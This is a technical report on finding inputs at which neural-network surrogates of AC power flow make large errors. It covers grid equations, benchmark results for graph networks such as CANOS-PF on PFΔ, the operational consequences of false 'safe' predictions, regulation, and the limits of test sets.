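# Stress-testing machine-learning surrogates of AC power flow with adversarially chosen inputs

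## What is an AC power flow surrogate, and what counts as an error?

AC power flow is the calculation that gives the voltage at every point of an alternating-current grid, and the power in every line, for given loads and generator settings. Grid operators repeat it all day. To check the effect of losing each line or generator, they may need thousands of solutions within about five minutes, according to *PF∆* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark dataset of solved cases. Numerical solvers are accurate but slow at that scale, so researchers have trained neural networks, called surrogates, to approximate the answer directly from the inputs. A surrogate's average error on test cases is often small, but its error at particular inputs can still be large. Stress-testing uses an optimisation program to search for those inputs instead of relying on a random sample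 to include them.

### Buses, power and per unit

Engineers represent a grid as a graph. The nodes are buses, where lines, generators and loads meet, and the edges are lines and transformers. In steady state, the voltage at a bus is a sine wave described by two numbers. The magnitude V is the size of the wave, and the angle θ is its timing relative to the wave at one chosen bus.

Power also has two components. Active power, p, does useful work, such as turning motors and heating rooms. Reactive power, q, flows back and forth between source and load in every cycle and does no net work. It still matters to operators because a load that draws a lot of reactive power lowers the voltage around it. The net injection at a bus is the power its generators produce minus the power its loads consume.

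Nearly all the numbers in this field are in per unit (p.u.), meaning fractions of a fixed base value. A voltage of 1.0 p.u. is the nominal voltage, and 0.94 p.u. is 6% below it. For power, the base is often 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), so a small per-unit value can represent a lot of power. In *CANOS*, Piloto, Liguori and colleagues (2024) convert a violation of 0.154 p.u. at one generator to about 15 megawatts, and one of 4.03 p.u. to 403 megawatts.

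Each bus therefore has four quantities: V, θ, p and q. The type of bus determines which two are inputs to the calculation and which two are outputs.

| Bus type | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| PQ (usually a load) | p, q | V, θ |
| PV (a generator that holds its voltage) | p, V | θ, q |
| Reference (also "slack") | V, θ | p, q |

The reference bus sets the zero for voltage angles, which only have meaning relative to one another. Its power is also left free to make up for what the lines lose as heat, because that amount is unknown until the problem is solved.

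### The equations and how a solver treats them

The physics comes down to a balance: the power injected at a bus equals the power that leaves it through the lines. For bus i, with the sums running over all buses j (including i itself) and θᵢⱼ = θᵢ − θⱼ, the two balance equations are

pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

qᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ)

The constants G and B describe how easily current passes between each pair of buses, and they are zero where no line exists. The unknown voltage magnitudes multiply one another and the unknown angles appear inside sines and cosines, so no general formula solves the equations. The equations contain no equipment limits, so a state with a voltage of 0.6 p.u. can satisfy them even though no operator would want to run a grid at that voltage.

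The standard solver uses the Newton–Raphson method:

1. Guess the unknown voltages. The usual "flat start" sets magnitudes to 1 and angles to 0.
2. Put the guess into the equations and compute the mismatch at each bus.
3. Replace the curved equations by their tangents at the guess. The matrix of slopes is the Jacobian.
4. Solve the resulting linear system for a correction, apply it, and repeat until the mismatch falls below a tolerance.

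The standard 14-bus test grid has nine PQ buses, four PV buses and a reference bus. Solving its power flow means finding 13 voltage angles and 9 voltage magnitudes from 22 equations. Direct substitution then gives the remaining outputs, which are the reactive power at the PV buses, the active and reactive power at the reference bus, and all the line flows.

Rivera and colleagues report mismatches of about 10⁻⁶ per unit when their solver converges. On test sets that deliberately included cases close to having no solution, it converged from a flat start in 95.2% of cases on a 57-bus grid, 65.7% on a 118-bus grid and 43.4% on a 500-bus grid.

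### A grid with two buses

The smallest example already shows most of the trouble. A reference bus holds its voltage at 1 p.u. and feeds a single load through a line with a reactance of 0.2 p.u. and no resistance. The load draws reactive power Q and no active power. With no active power to carry, the angle difference is zero. The line's susceptance, the inverse of its reactance, is 5, and the reactive balance at the load becomes −Q = 5V² − 5V, or

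V² − V + 0.2Q = 0.

This is a quadratic, with solutions V = (1 ± √(1 − 0.8Q))/2. The plus sign gives the normal operating voltage.

| Load Q (p.u.) | Normal solution | Low-voltage solution | Change in normal V per unit of extra Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.887 | 0.113 | −0.26 |
| 1.2 | 0.600 | 0.400 | −1.00 |
| 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 | unbounded |

When Q exceeds 1.25, the number under the square root is negative and no steady state exists. *A Theory of Solvability for Lossless Power Flow Equations* (Simpson-Porco, 2017) gives the general condition for a two-bus system of this kind, including active power P. For these numbers, the condition is 0.8Q + 0.16P² < 1, so active load reduces the same margin.

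Voltage falls faster as load approaches the limit. The first 0.05 of load lowers it by about 0.01, while the last 0.05, from 1.2 to 1.25, lowers it by 0.10. A plot of voltage against load bends back on itself at the limit, where the two solutions meet. Engineers call this point the nose. The slope of the balance equation, 10V − 5, is zero there. In a larger grid, the counterpart of this zero slope is a singular Jacobian, from which Newton's method can't compute a unique next step.

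Physically, the danger is voltage collapse. *Voltage collapse in complex power grids* (Simpson-Porco, Dörfler and Bullo, 2016) describes blackouts in which voltages declined slowly and then fell sharply. Reaching the nose does not always lead to such a blackout. *Embedding AC Power Flow in the Complex Plane Part II* (2016) treats the nose as the onset of collapse, with the outcome depending on dynamics that the power flow equations leave out.

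The low-voltage solution also satisfies the equations. At Q = 0.5, it delivers the same reactive power as the high-voltage solution, but at 0.113 p.u. and with about eight times the current. The solution a solver returns depends on its starting point. Newton's method goes from V = 1 to 0.9, 0.8875 and 0.8873, while from V = 0 it goes to 0.1, 0.1125 and settles at 0.1127.

The unwanted solution can be harder to recognise. *Appearance of multiple stable load flow solutions under power flow reversal conditions* (2014) constructs a three-bus example in which a local network that exports reactive power has two nearly identical solutions, both within 10% of nominal voltage. Closeness to 1 p.u. is therefore a reasonable but fallible guide to the right solution.

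### What the surrogate learns

A power flow surrogate is a function with the same inputs and outputs as the solver. For the 14-bus grid, it takes 28 known bus quantities and the line data as input and returns the 28 unknown bus quantities. Training adjusts its parameters until its outputs are close to the correct ones on many thousands of examples.

Many recent surrogates are graph neural networks, which pass information from bus to bus along the lines of the grid. A good example is CANOS-PF. Rivera and colleagues adapted it from CANOS, which Piloto and colleagues built at Google DeepMind for the related problem of AC optimal power flow. CANOS-PF works in four stages.

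In the first stage, a linear layer encodes each bus, generator, load and line by turning a short list of numbers, such as a load's demand or a line's reactance, into a longer vector. The second stage is message passing. For each connection, a small network computes a message from the connection's own vector and the vectors at its two ends. Each bus pools the messages that reach it, and another small network uses the result to update the bus's vector. After one round, a bus holds information about its immediate neighbours, and each further round extends this by one more connection. The third stage decodes the final vectors into voltages and generator powers. The fourth stage uses no learned network. CANOS-PF calculates the line flows and the power at the reference bus by putting its predicted voltages into the exact formulas.

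The scheme resembles the physics, since the rest of the grid affects a bus through its neighbours. One design in *Study Design and Demystification of Physics Informed Neural Networks* (Leyli-abadi, Marot and Picault, 2025) builds a simplified linear form of power flow into the messages. Each message is the neighbour's voltage angle multiplied by a constant of the line, so that the messages account for the power arriving at the bus. CANOS-PF instead learns its messages in training. Its connections follow the grid, but nothing in the second stage guarantees power balance.

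Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, trained the copy of CANOS-PF most important to this report. It operates on the 14-bus grid and uses vectors of 128 numbers, 15 rounds of message passing and about 7.5 million parameters. No two buses in a connected 14-bus grid can be more than 13 lines apart, so 15 rounds are enough for every load to influence every prediction, and any errors are not caused by information failing to reach part of the grid.

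Surrogates differ in their training objectives. The objective for CANOS-PF penalises both distance from the solver's answers and violations of the physical equations. PowerFlowNet, another graph network in the same benchmark, trains only on distance from the solved answers. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) minimises only the squared mismatch of the equations, so it needs no solved examples. Surrogates also differ in how many grids they cover. In *PowerModelsGAT-AI*, Ezeakunne, Tabarez and colleagues (2026) trained a single model on 13 grids at once and report an average normalised error of 0.89% in voltage magnitude.

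### Power flow is not optimal power flow

AC power flow and AC optimal power flow (AC-OPF) share equations, and researchers working on surrogates move freely between the two problems. A power flow calculation takes the generator settings as inputs and computes the resulting state of the grid. In AC-OPF, the solver chooses the settings, looking for the cheapest ones that satisfy the power flow equations and keep voltages, line loadings and generator outputs within limits.

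An AC-OPF surrogate such as *LUMINA* (2026) takes in the grid and its loads and predicts generator outputs and voltages. It can fail by predicting settings that cost too much or overload a line. These errors do not apply to a power flow surrogate, which predicts the state that the operator's own settings would produce. It fails when it predicts that state wrongly, for instance by placing a voltage inside its limit when the true one is outside.

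This difference affects the network's design. CANOS restricts its predicted voltages and generator powers to their permitted ranges, because an optimal solution has to lie there. CANOS-PF omits this restriction, which suits a problem whose true answer may break a limit. People also use the two calculations in sequence. Piloto and colleagues ran an ordinary power flow on CANOS's proposed settings, which restored the balance at every bus but changed other quantities. This caused the 15-megawatt violation mentioned above at the reference bus, which had to absorb the difference.

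### Two ways to measure an error

The obvious way to measure a surrogate's error is to run the solver on the same input and subtract its answer from the surrogate's. The error can be computed over all outputs at once, as a mean squared error, or for a single output, such as the voltage at bus 12.

The other measure is the power-balance residual, which can be computed without a solver. It measures how far the predicted state is from satisfying the two balance equations. If Δpᵢ and Δqᵢ are the active and reactive mismatches at bus i, the residual at that bus is √(Δpᵢ² + Δqᵢ²), and a study may report its mean or maximum over the buses. On an intact 118-bus grid, CANOS-PF had a mean residual of about 0.04 p.u., roughly ten thousand times the solver's.

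An exact normal solution has zero residual and zero distance from the normal solution. Otherwise the two measures can disagree, most clearly when one input has several solutions. Suppose a surrogate of the two-bus grid returns a voltage of 0.113 p.u. at Q = 0.5. The residual is almost zero because 0.113 solves the equation, but the distance from the normal solution is 0.77 p.u., which is a very large voltage error. Rivera and colleagues chose the residual for their benchmark with this ambiguity in mind. Their dataset stores whichever solution the solver reached, so a distance-based score would penalise a surrogate for finding another valid one. The residual is fairer to the surrogate, but that may matter less to an operator who needs to know the actual voltage. The benchmark also checks whether the predicted voltages and powers look plausible.

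The measures also diverge close to the nose, where the grid is in most danger. In this small system, the residual is least informative there because the balance equation is nearly flat. At Q = 1.2, the true voltage is 0.6, and a prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.10 but leaves a residual of only 0.05. At Q = 1.3, no solution exists, yet the same prediction again leaves a residual of 0.05.

Conversely, tiny voltage errors can leave large residuals. For example, two buses might both have a true voltage of 1.00 p.u. and be joined by a short line with a reactance of 0.01 p.u. If the surrogate puts both at 1.01, the errors cancel and the predicted reactive power flow between them is zero. If it puts one at 1.01 and the other at 0.99, the errors are the same size but have opposite signs, and the predicted flow is about 2 p.u., or 200 megavars on the usual base.

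Kim, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent*, measured this effect on a model of the British grid with 2,224 buses. They identified the main patterns in which solved voltages vary together, and compared random errors along those patterns with errors of the same size across them. The errors across the patterns typically left a residual more than 1,500 times larger. For the actual errors of four trained surrogates, the ratio was smaller, ranging from about 5 to about 580.

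Two of those surrogates, GridSFM and an adapted version of LUMINA, had nearly the same typical voltage error, 0.029 and 0.027 p.u. Their mean residuals were 0.27 and 1.30, although the second figure varied widely between training runs. In Kim and colleagues' results, a baseline that ignores the loads and always returns each bus's average voltage beat three of the four uncorrected networks on both voltage-magnitude error and mean residual. The baseline did far worse on angles, and all four networks beat it on the other two measures after a correction fitted to the training data. Still, a surrogate can score respectably on either measure while hardly responding to its input.

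The 118-bus results of Rivera and colleagues also show that the residual can fail to reveal large errors. On the intact grid, PowerFlowNet had a mean residual of 0.34 p.u., and GNS-S, a network trained on the balance equations without solved cases, had one of 0.35 p.u. The average active power at the reference bus was 22.5 p.u. in the solved cases, 22.7 in PowerFlowNet's predictions and 8.0 in those of GNS-S. CANOS-PF computes the power at the reference bus from its own predicted voltages, so its residual at that bus is always zero, even if the voltages are wrong.

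An adversarial input is an allowed input found by searching for places where the surrogate is badly wrong. The term comes from research on image classifiers and suggests an attacker, but none is needed, and the input may be an ordinary combination of generator settings. In Parker's formulation, an input is allowed if each of its values lies between a stated lower and upper bound. The error is the difference between the surrogate's output and a solution of the power flow equations, measured one output at a time. This is the first of the two measures, so where the equations have more than one solution, the size of the error depends on which one the search uses as the reference.

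## Where would a wrong prediction matter in running a grid?

A wrong prediction matters to an operator when it changes a decision. Most of these decisions compare a predicted value with a limit, so the effect of an error usually depends on where the limit lies. In the two-bus grid, for example, suppose the lowest permitted voltage is 0.94 p.u., which the true voltage reaches when the load draws 0.282 p.u. of reactive power. One surrogate always predicts a voltage 0.02 p.u. too high, and another 0.02 p.u. too low.

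| Load Q (p.u.) | True voltage | Surrogate that predicts too high | Surrogate that predicts too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.980 | 1.000, correct "safe" | 0.960, correct "safe" |
| 0.24 | 0.949 | 0.969, correct "safe" | 0.929, false alarm |
| 0.32 | 0.931 | 0.951, false "safe" | 0.911, correct alarm |
| 0.40 | 0.912 | 0.932, correct alarm | 0.892, correct alarm |

At a load of 0.10, neither surrogate's error matters. At 0.24, one surrogate raises a false alarm, so the operator spends money or effort on a problem that does not exist. At 0.32, the other gives a false "safe", so the operator leaves the voltage below its limit. Parker's smallest-change search looks only for false "safe" results. On the 14-bus grid, it accepts only cases where the predicted voltage is at least 0.94 p.u. and the true voltage is 0.90 or less.

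Whether anyone notices a wrong prediction depends on how the operator uses it. The consequences below are inferred from how each task works, not from recorded incidents.

### Contingency analysis

Operators use contingency analysis to predict what would happen if the grid lost a component. A program removes a line or generator from a model of the grid's current state, computes the new voltages and flows, and compares them with the limits. If losing a line would push a voltage too low, the operator can act in advance, for example by switching in a capacitor bank, which supplies reactive power.

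After a false "safe", the operator does nothing, which causes no harm unless the component fails. The outcome then depends on which prediction was wrong. If the surrogate predicted too high a voltage, the real one may be below its limit, perhaps close to the nose of the power-voltage curve. If it predicted too low a line flow, the line may overload, heat up and sag until protective equipment disconnects it and its power shifts to neighbouring lines. An error in reactive power can mean a loss of voltage control, because a PV bus holds its voltage only until its generator reaches its reactive power limit. Parker found errors in reactive power of up to 3.7 p.u. on the 14-bus grid, and counts reactive power and voltage magnitude among the outputs that operators most need to predict accurately.

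An operator could use the surrogate as a screen and run the exact solver only on the cases it flags. If the surrogate flags 100 of 5,000 possible outages, the solver will expose any false alarms among those 100, but it won't check the other 4,900. It will therefore miss any dangerous outage that the surrogate wrongly marked safe, which is a more harmful error than a false alarm. A random spot check of 50 unflagged cases would have about a 1% chance of including any particular error of this kind. Otherwise the operator has to rely on live measurements, which show a low voltage only after the outage has happened.

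Still, the alternative to a surrogate may be another approximation. According to Rivera and colleagues, operators use a linear one called DC power flow for this work. It sets every voltage magnitude to 1 p.u. and ignores reactive power, so it can't predict low voltage. A surrogate could be an improvement even if it occasionally makes large errors. But engineers know in advance what DC power flow leaves out, while a surrogate's voltages look equally precise whether they are right or wrong.

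### Network configuration

Operators can sometimes relieve an overloaded line by changing the network, for example by switching out another line or splitting a bus so that power takes a different route. Rivera and colleagues cite 65,000 possible configurations for a single substation on a 118-bus grid, and each needs its own power flow calculation. A surrogate could rank them all, and the solver would then check only the best few.

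In this task, the later solver check is good at catching a false "safe". Acting on one could relieve one line and overload another, but an operator would only use a configuration ranked near the top of the list, and the solver checks those. The operator would also need a new contingency analysis, because a grid with a line switched out has fewer spare routes. A false alarm is more likely to go unnoticed because it removes a good configuration from the list. The operator may then pay for more expensive generation to relieve the overload.

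### Dispatch

Dispatch means choosing how much each generator should produce. Piloto and colleagues report that CANOS comes within 1% of the lowest cost in as little as 33 to 65 milliseconds. They note that operators already use approximations of AC optimal power flow because the exact problem takes too long to solve.

A single exact power flow on the final settings is quick enough to run before anyone sends them to the generators, and it exposes errors in the predicted voltages, reactive powers and line flows. It does not show whether cheaper settings existed or whether the grid would withstand the loss of a line. If the operator skips this check, automatic controls will correct a modest imbalance in active power within seconds to minutes, but an overloaded line usually needs someone to act.

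Piloto and colleagues suggest extending the approach to unit commitment, which means deciding ahead of time which power plants to start. An error there would be harder to undo, because a large thermal plant can take hours to start.

### Planning

Planners study the grid months or years ahead, for example to decide whether a data centre can connect at a particular place. ThinkLabs AI (2026), a company that sells AI models of the grid, says engineers at Southern California Edison, a large utility, spend an average of six hours on each customer project, and requests take 30 to 35 days because of a backlog. The company says its system can process a year of hourly power flow data for more than 100 circuits in under three minutes. That is more than 876,000 combinations of hour and circuit, far too many for an engineer to read through.

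If the surrogate wrongly predicts that a new load is safe, the utility could approve it even though the local grid can't supply it at an acceptable voltage in some hours of the year. A detailed study before construction should catch the mistake. Without one, the utility may learn of it from voltage measurements after the customer has connected. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary upgrade or a rejected site.

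Researchers at the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory are developing a tool, GridSearch, to prescreen thousands of possible connection points, according to R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*. If planners study only the sites that pass, they will never learn which sites were wrongly rejected.

### How a bad input could arise

None of this can happen unless the surrogate receives an input at which it is badly wrong. Such an input could come from natural conditions, an optimiser, mistaken data or deliberate tampering.

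A heatwave can raise demand across a whole region, and a storm can bring down several lines in the same valley. Rivera and colleagues deliberately varied their dataset, but they removed at most two randomly chosen components from each case, so it does not cover the loss of three neighbouring lines. In *Closing the Loop*, Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) warn that a model can do very well on its test data and very poorly in conditions unlike them, which leads people to trust it too much. The grid also tends to have less margin in extreme conditions, so the same size of error is more likely to put a prediction on the wrong side of a limit.

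An optimiser can select an input that the surrogate gets wrong during normal grid operation. Stiasny and colleagues point to research in which embedding a surrogate made an intractable optimisation problem solvable. But the optimiser selects the settings with the best predicted results, so it tends to favour those where the surrogate's error makes the result look better than it is. Suppose an optimiser has to serve as much load as possible on the two-bus grid, using the surrogate that predicts 0.02 p.u. too high. It will raise the load until the predicted voltage falls to 0.94, which happens at 0.368 p.u., where the true voltage is 0.92. If the load varied naturally, it would fall in the false "safe" range, between 0.282 and 0.368, only some of the time, whereas the optimiser chooses the top of that range every time.

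Parker's searches also hold the loads fixed and vary only the generators' power and voltage settings. A dispatch program controls those same settings, so it could in principle arrive at similar inputs without anyone looking for errors.

Choosing from a list has a similar effect. Suppose that 20 of the 65,000 substation configurations would relieve an overloaded line, and that the surrogate wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the others. It would accept about 65 bad configurations and at most 20 good ones, so at least three-quarters of those it accepts would be bad, even though it classifies about 99.9% of all configurations correctly.

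The input data can also be wrong, because a meter has drifted or a database still lists a line as in service after a crew has disconnected it. An exact solver given the same data will accurately solve a grid that differs from the real one, so solving again does not expose the mistake. The surrogate may add its own error if the faulty data form a combination that never occurred in training. Badly wrong data can also prevent a solver from converging, which serves as an accidental warning, but a surrogate will usually return an answer even where no solution exists.

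Someone with access to the measurements could also falsify them. This is a known concern for state estimators, which combine raw measurements into a consistent picture of the grid. If the attacker makes a small change to exploit a weakness in the surrogate, solving the same case exactly will reveal the error. But if the false data describe a quite different state of the grid, the surrogate and the solver may give the same wrong answer, and the operator needs independent measurements to discover it. Exploiting a weakness in the surrogate would probably require detailed knowledge of it as well as access to its inputs. Both are already available to an optimiser built around the surrogate, so such an input is more likely to come from an optimiser than from an attacker.

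### Are operators using these surrogates?

No grid operator appears to have publicly reported in 2025 or 2026 that it relies on an AC power flow surrogate in its control room. The closest documented use is planning work at Southern California Edison, which looks like a trial. ThinkLabs AI describes a first phase that covered one subsystem of the utility's area, and says continuous analysis of thousands of circuits could follow. In the announcement, the utility's executive says the technology "will be" important to its plans. A Microsoft executive calls AI grid modelling "operational" in the same announcement, but ThinkLabs AI built the system on Microsoft's cloud platform, so Microsoft has a commercial interest in the claim.

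GridSearch is also still in development. Hendrik Hamann, a chief AI scientist at Brookhaven, told a conference that simulation studies for connecting data centres, which used to take months or years, now take minutes. R&D World also reports a partnership with Amazon's cloud business, announced in late June, to speed up development.

ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, appears to be at a similar stage. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025) lists uses in both operations and planning, and describes systems that can give operators real-time recommendations, which leaves the decision with a person. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December 2026 that ERCOT was working with MIT on machine learning for interconnection planning. The US Department of Energy is paying for tools closer to the control room. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson,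 2026) reports that the department's Genesis Mission funds AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

Utilities do use AI for other work. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first, and reports that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why".

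The lack of a documented control-room surrogate is only weak evidence that none exists, because these statements all come from the United States and operators might not publish details of the software they run.

### What do the rules require?

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. In July 2026, the EU adopted a regulation postponing the duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

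The amended Act counts a component as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. On a plain reading, a surrogate that screens outages in a control room could qualify, because wrongly classing an outage as safe might contribute to a blackout or damage equipment. The case is weaker for a tool that prescreens connection sites. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offer examples that help with such questions, but the Commission published them in May only for consultation. The law firm Cuatrecasas says that classification under the draft depends on a system's intended purpose, and that human involvement does not rule out the high-risk category. Describing a surrogate as decision support would therefore not be enough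 to exempt it.

The duties include risk management and quality management. The amending regulation lists poor robustness or accuracy, and vulnerability to third-party attacks, among the risks these duties address. The duties do not set a maximum error for a power flow surrogate.

A system in service before the December 2027 date is exempt from the rules unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Surrogates need retraining as grids change, so they could lose this exemption if retraining counts as a significant design change.

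The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. It has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, according to the American Public Power Association. The white paper does not bind operators, and there appears to be no NERC standard specifically for power flow surrogates.

The industry is also preparing voluntary guidance. In August 2026, EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, launched SAFERai.power to develop a common risk framework and an open-source toolkit for judging whether an AI system is ready for use at a utility. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC and the grid operators PJM and MISO among the founding members. EPRI plans to sort uses into tiers and cover failure modes, so the framework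 could require stronger evidence for a contingency screen than for a planning tool.

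## Why do ordinary test sets miss the worst errors?

Researchers usually generate training and test cases with the same program, so the test measures how well a surrogate handles cases like those it was trained on. In the two-bus grid, suppose the surrogate is a straight line through the true voltages at loads of 0 and 0.5 p.u. If every test case also has a load between 0 and 0.5, no error can exceed 0.004 p.u., and the surrogate looks excellent. At a load of 1.2, it predicts a voltage of 0.73 instead of the true 0.60, an error about 36 times as large. Between 0 and 0.5, the line runs slightly below the true voltage and can only raise false alarms, but above 0.5 it runs too high and can report an unsafe voltage as safe.

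When a model has one input, it is easy to see where the test data stop. A model of a real grid has dozens or hundreds of inputs, and a dataset can cover the full range of each one while leaving out most of their combinations.

### How researchers make the cases

Most researchers lack data from real grids, so they generate synthetic cases. They take a published test grid, vary the loads and generator settings, remove a line or generator, and run a solver, keeping the case only if the solver converges. Each of these steps limits what the dataset can contain.

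A common way to vary loads is to multiply each one by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. Rivera and colleagues found that this gives too little variety, probably because high loads cancel low ones. If 100 equal loads vary independently in this way, total demand stays within about 2.3% of normal in 95% of cases, so a region-wide heatwave would almost never appear. Ezeakunne and colleagues avoid this by multiplying three random factors: one for the whole grid (0.7 to 1.3), one for all buses with a similar nominal voltage (0.75 to 1.25) and one for the single bus (0.95 to 1.05). This lets total demand swing widely, but the loads at two buses that share the voltage factor can differ by at most about 11% relative to their normal levels. The samples therefore leave out cases where one town's demand soars while its neighbour's falls.

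Generator settings are harder to vary well. Datasets for AC optimal power flow contain only the cheapest settings for each load pattern, which is too narrow a range for a power flow surrogate. Rivera and colleagues shuffle the costs among the generators and solve a modified optimisation problem with the shuffled costs. These settings vary much more, but each is still the solver's cheapest answer for some assignment of costs. A combination that no assignment would make cheapest never appears in the data, although it may be well within the generators' limits.

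The last step is to discard cases for which the solver finds no solution, so a surrogate's response to those inputs is never scored. Rivera and colleagues list the detection of unsolvable cases as an open problem. Their dataset does keep states that break the limits on reactive power, line flows and load-bus voltages, because they dropped those limits from their optimisation. On the intact 118-bus grid, load-bus voltages in the solved cases go as low as 0.69 p.u.

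### What PFΔ contains

PFΔ has 859,800 solved cases on grids of 14, 30, 57, 118, 500 and 2,000 buses. The five smaller grids have 159,600 cases each, and the largest has 61,800 because its cases take a lot of computing time. Rivera and colleagues draw the load patterns uniformly from a region that contains all the feasible ones, and cut off any part of the region that they can prove has no solution.

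They also vary the state of the equipment. In N cases the grid is intact, in N-1 cases one line or generator is out of service, and in N-2 cases two are. Each of the five smaller grids has the following cases:

| Condition | Training: ordinary | Training: approaching the limit | Training: close to infeasible | Test: ordinary | Test: close to infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 54,000 | 14,400 | 3,600 | 2,000 | 200 |
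| N-1 | 27,000 | 14,400 | 3,600 | 2,000 | 200 |
| N-2 | 18,000 | 14,400 | 3,600 | 2,000 | 200 |

The close-to-infeasible cases sit at the nose of the power-voltage curve. To find them, Rivera and colleagues take a random case and scale all its loads and generator outputs towards 2.5 times their starting values. At each step, the program extrapolates along the curve to estimate the next solution, then corrects the estimate with Newton's method. It saves the case where the curve bends back, and it saves the four points before that as the "approaching" cases. In the two-bus grid, a case starting at 0.5 p.u. would have a target of 1.25, which happens to be exactly the nose.

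This improves on datasets that stay near normal operation. But because everything grows by the same factor, the procedure approaches the limit in only one direction from each starting case. It does not search for cases where a grid runs out of margin because demand rises in only one city.

### How the networks and the solver did

Rivera and colleagues tested three graph networks, mainly on the 118-bus grid. The table gives the power-balance residual in per unit for networks trained on ordinary N, N-1 and N-2 cases. Each cell lists the average residual and then the largest, both as means over three training runs.

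| Network | N | N-1 | N-2 | Close to infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANOS-PF | 0.040 / 1.0 | 0.056 / 6.9 | 0.063 / 4.5 | 0.72 / 40 |
| GNS-S | 0.35 / 11 | 0.38 / 21 | 0.39 / 18 | 0.77 / 19 |
| PowerFlowNet | 0.34 / 10 | 0.40 / 35 | 0.42 / 35 | 1.1 / 35 |

CANOS-PF is clearly the best on average, yet it has the largest single error in the table. That error, a residual of 40 p.u. at one bus, is nearly twice the active power that the reference bus supplies in an average intact case. Even on intact cases, CANOS-PF's largest residual is 25 times its average. Rivera and colleagues plotted the largest residual in each test case. For all three networks, it was fairly low in most cases, with a long tail of much higher values.

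An ordinary test set can also rank a worse model above a better one. When Rivera and colleagues trained CANOS-PF only on intact cases, its average residual on intact test cases was 0.027, lower than the 0.040 in the table for the version trained with outages. On N-1 cases, its average residual was 0.70, more than 12 times the other version's, and its largest residual reached 240.

More data of the same kind would probably not have helped much. The intact-only version was trained on 54,000 cases, while a version trained on 18,000 cases that included outages averaged 0.12 on N-1 cases.

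Training on hard cases can make a network less accurate on ordinary ones. When CANOS-PF was trained only on cases that were close to infeasible or approaching it, its average residual at the limit halved to 0.37, but its residual on the intact grid rose more than tenfold, to 0.45. Training on a half-and-half mixture gave residuals of 0.43 at the limit and 0.12 on the intact grid. None of the three networks were accurate on a grid of a different size. After training on a 118-bus grid, CANOS-PF had an average residual of 1.7 p.u. on the 57-bus grid and 23 p.u. on the 500-bus grid.

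The conventional solver's 65.7% convergence rate on the 118-bus grid seems to reflect the flat start or the particular program more than the difficulty of the cases. Donnot, Tazi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses*, ran pandapower, another Newton–Raphson program, on PFΔ's 118-bus cases. It failed on only three of the close-to-infeasible ones, and its average residual on the rest was about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

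Donnot and colleagues also question the speed advantage. The fastest learned model they tested beat the fastest conventional program on one processor core, but not when that program used the whole processor.

Newer surrogates do much better on average. Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026), in *GENCO*, present a single network for power flow, optimal power flow and state estimation. Donnot and colleagues quote its 118-bus residuals on PFΔ as 0.0027 for intact cases and 0.22 for close-to-infeasible ones. These are about 15 times smaller than CANOS-PF's residuals on intact cases, but only about three times smaller on close-to-infeasible ones. The gap between the two kinds of case has therefore grown from 18 times with CANOS-PF to about 80 times, so a falling average is not good evidence that the worst errors are shrinking at the same pace.

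### How much can a clean test prove?

If a surrogate passes 48,600 independent test cases with no failures (errors above a size the operator has chosen), its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^48,600, or about 5%. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of cases, so with no failures in the 6,000 ordinary test cases on one PFΔ grid, it would be about 5 in 10,000.

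A failure rate of 6 in 100,000 can still produce many failures if the surrogate runs often. An operator who checks 5,000 outages every five minutes runs it 1.44 million times a day and could see almost 90 failures. These would probably cluster, because the grid usually changes little in five minutes. There might be none for weeks and then hundreds in one afternoon. The estimate also assumes that inputs in the control room follow the same distribution as the test cases, which is hard to defend when the test cases are synthetic.

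Test sets can also miss errors because the input space is so large. A surrogate might fail only when several generator settings are all in the lowest tenth of their ranges. If the test inputs were uniform and independent, four settings would all be that low in one case in 10,000, and six in one case in a million. A test of 48,600 cases would contain about five of the four-setting combinations, but would have only about a 5% chance of containing any with six. These figures are only illustrative, because real datasets are not uniform. In PFΔ, low voltage settings may well be rarer than this, because a cost-minimising solver tends to keep voltages high to reduce losses.

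Testing more cases helps on a small grid, up to a point. Donnot and colleagues estimate that their fastest solver can produce 8.9 million 14-bus cases in about a minute on one core. If none of those cases showed a large error, the upper limit on the rate of such errors would fall to about 3 in 10 million, and about nine of the cases would contain the six-setting combination. But each additional setting makes the combination ten times rarer. With ten settings it occurs once in 10 billion cases, and larger grids have far more than ten settings. An optimisation program can instead use the surrogate's structure to search for large errors.

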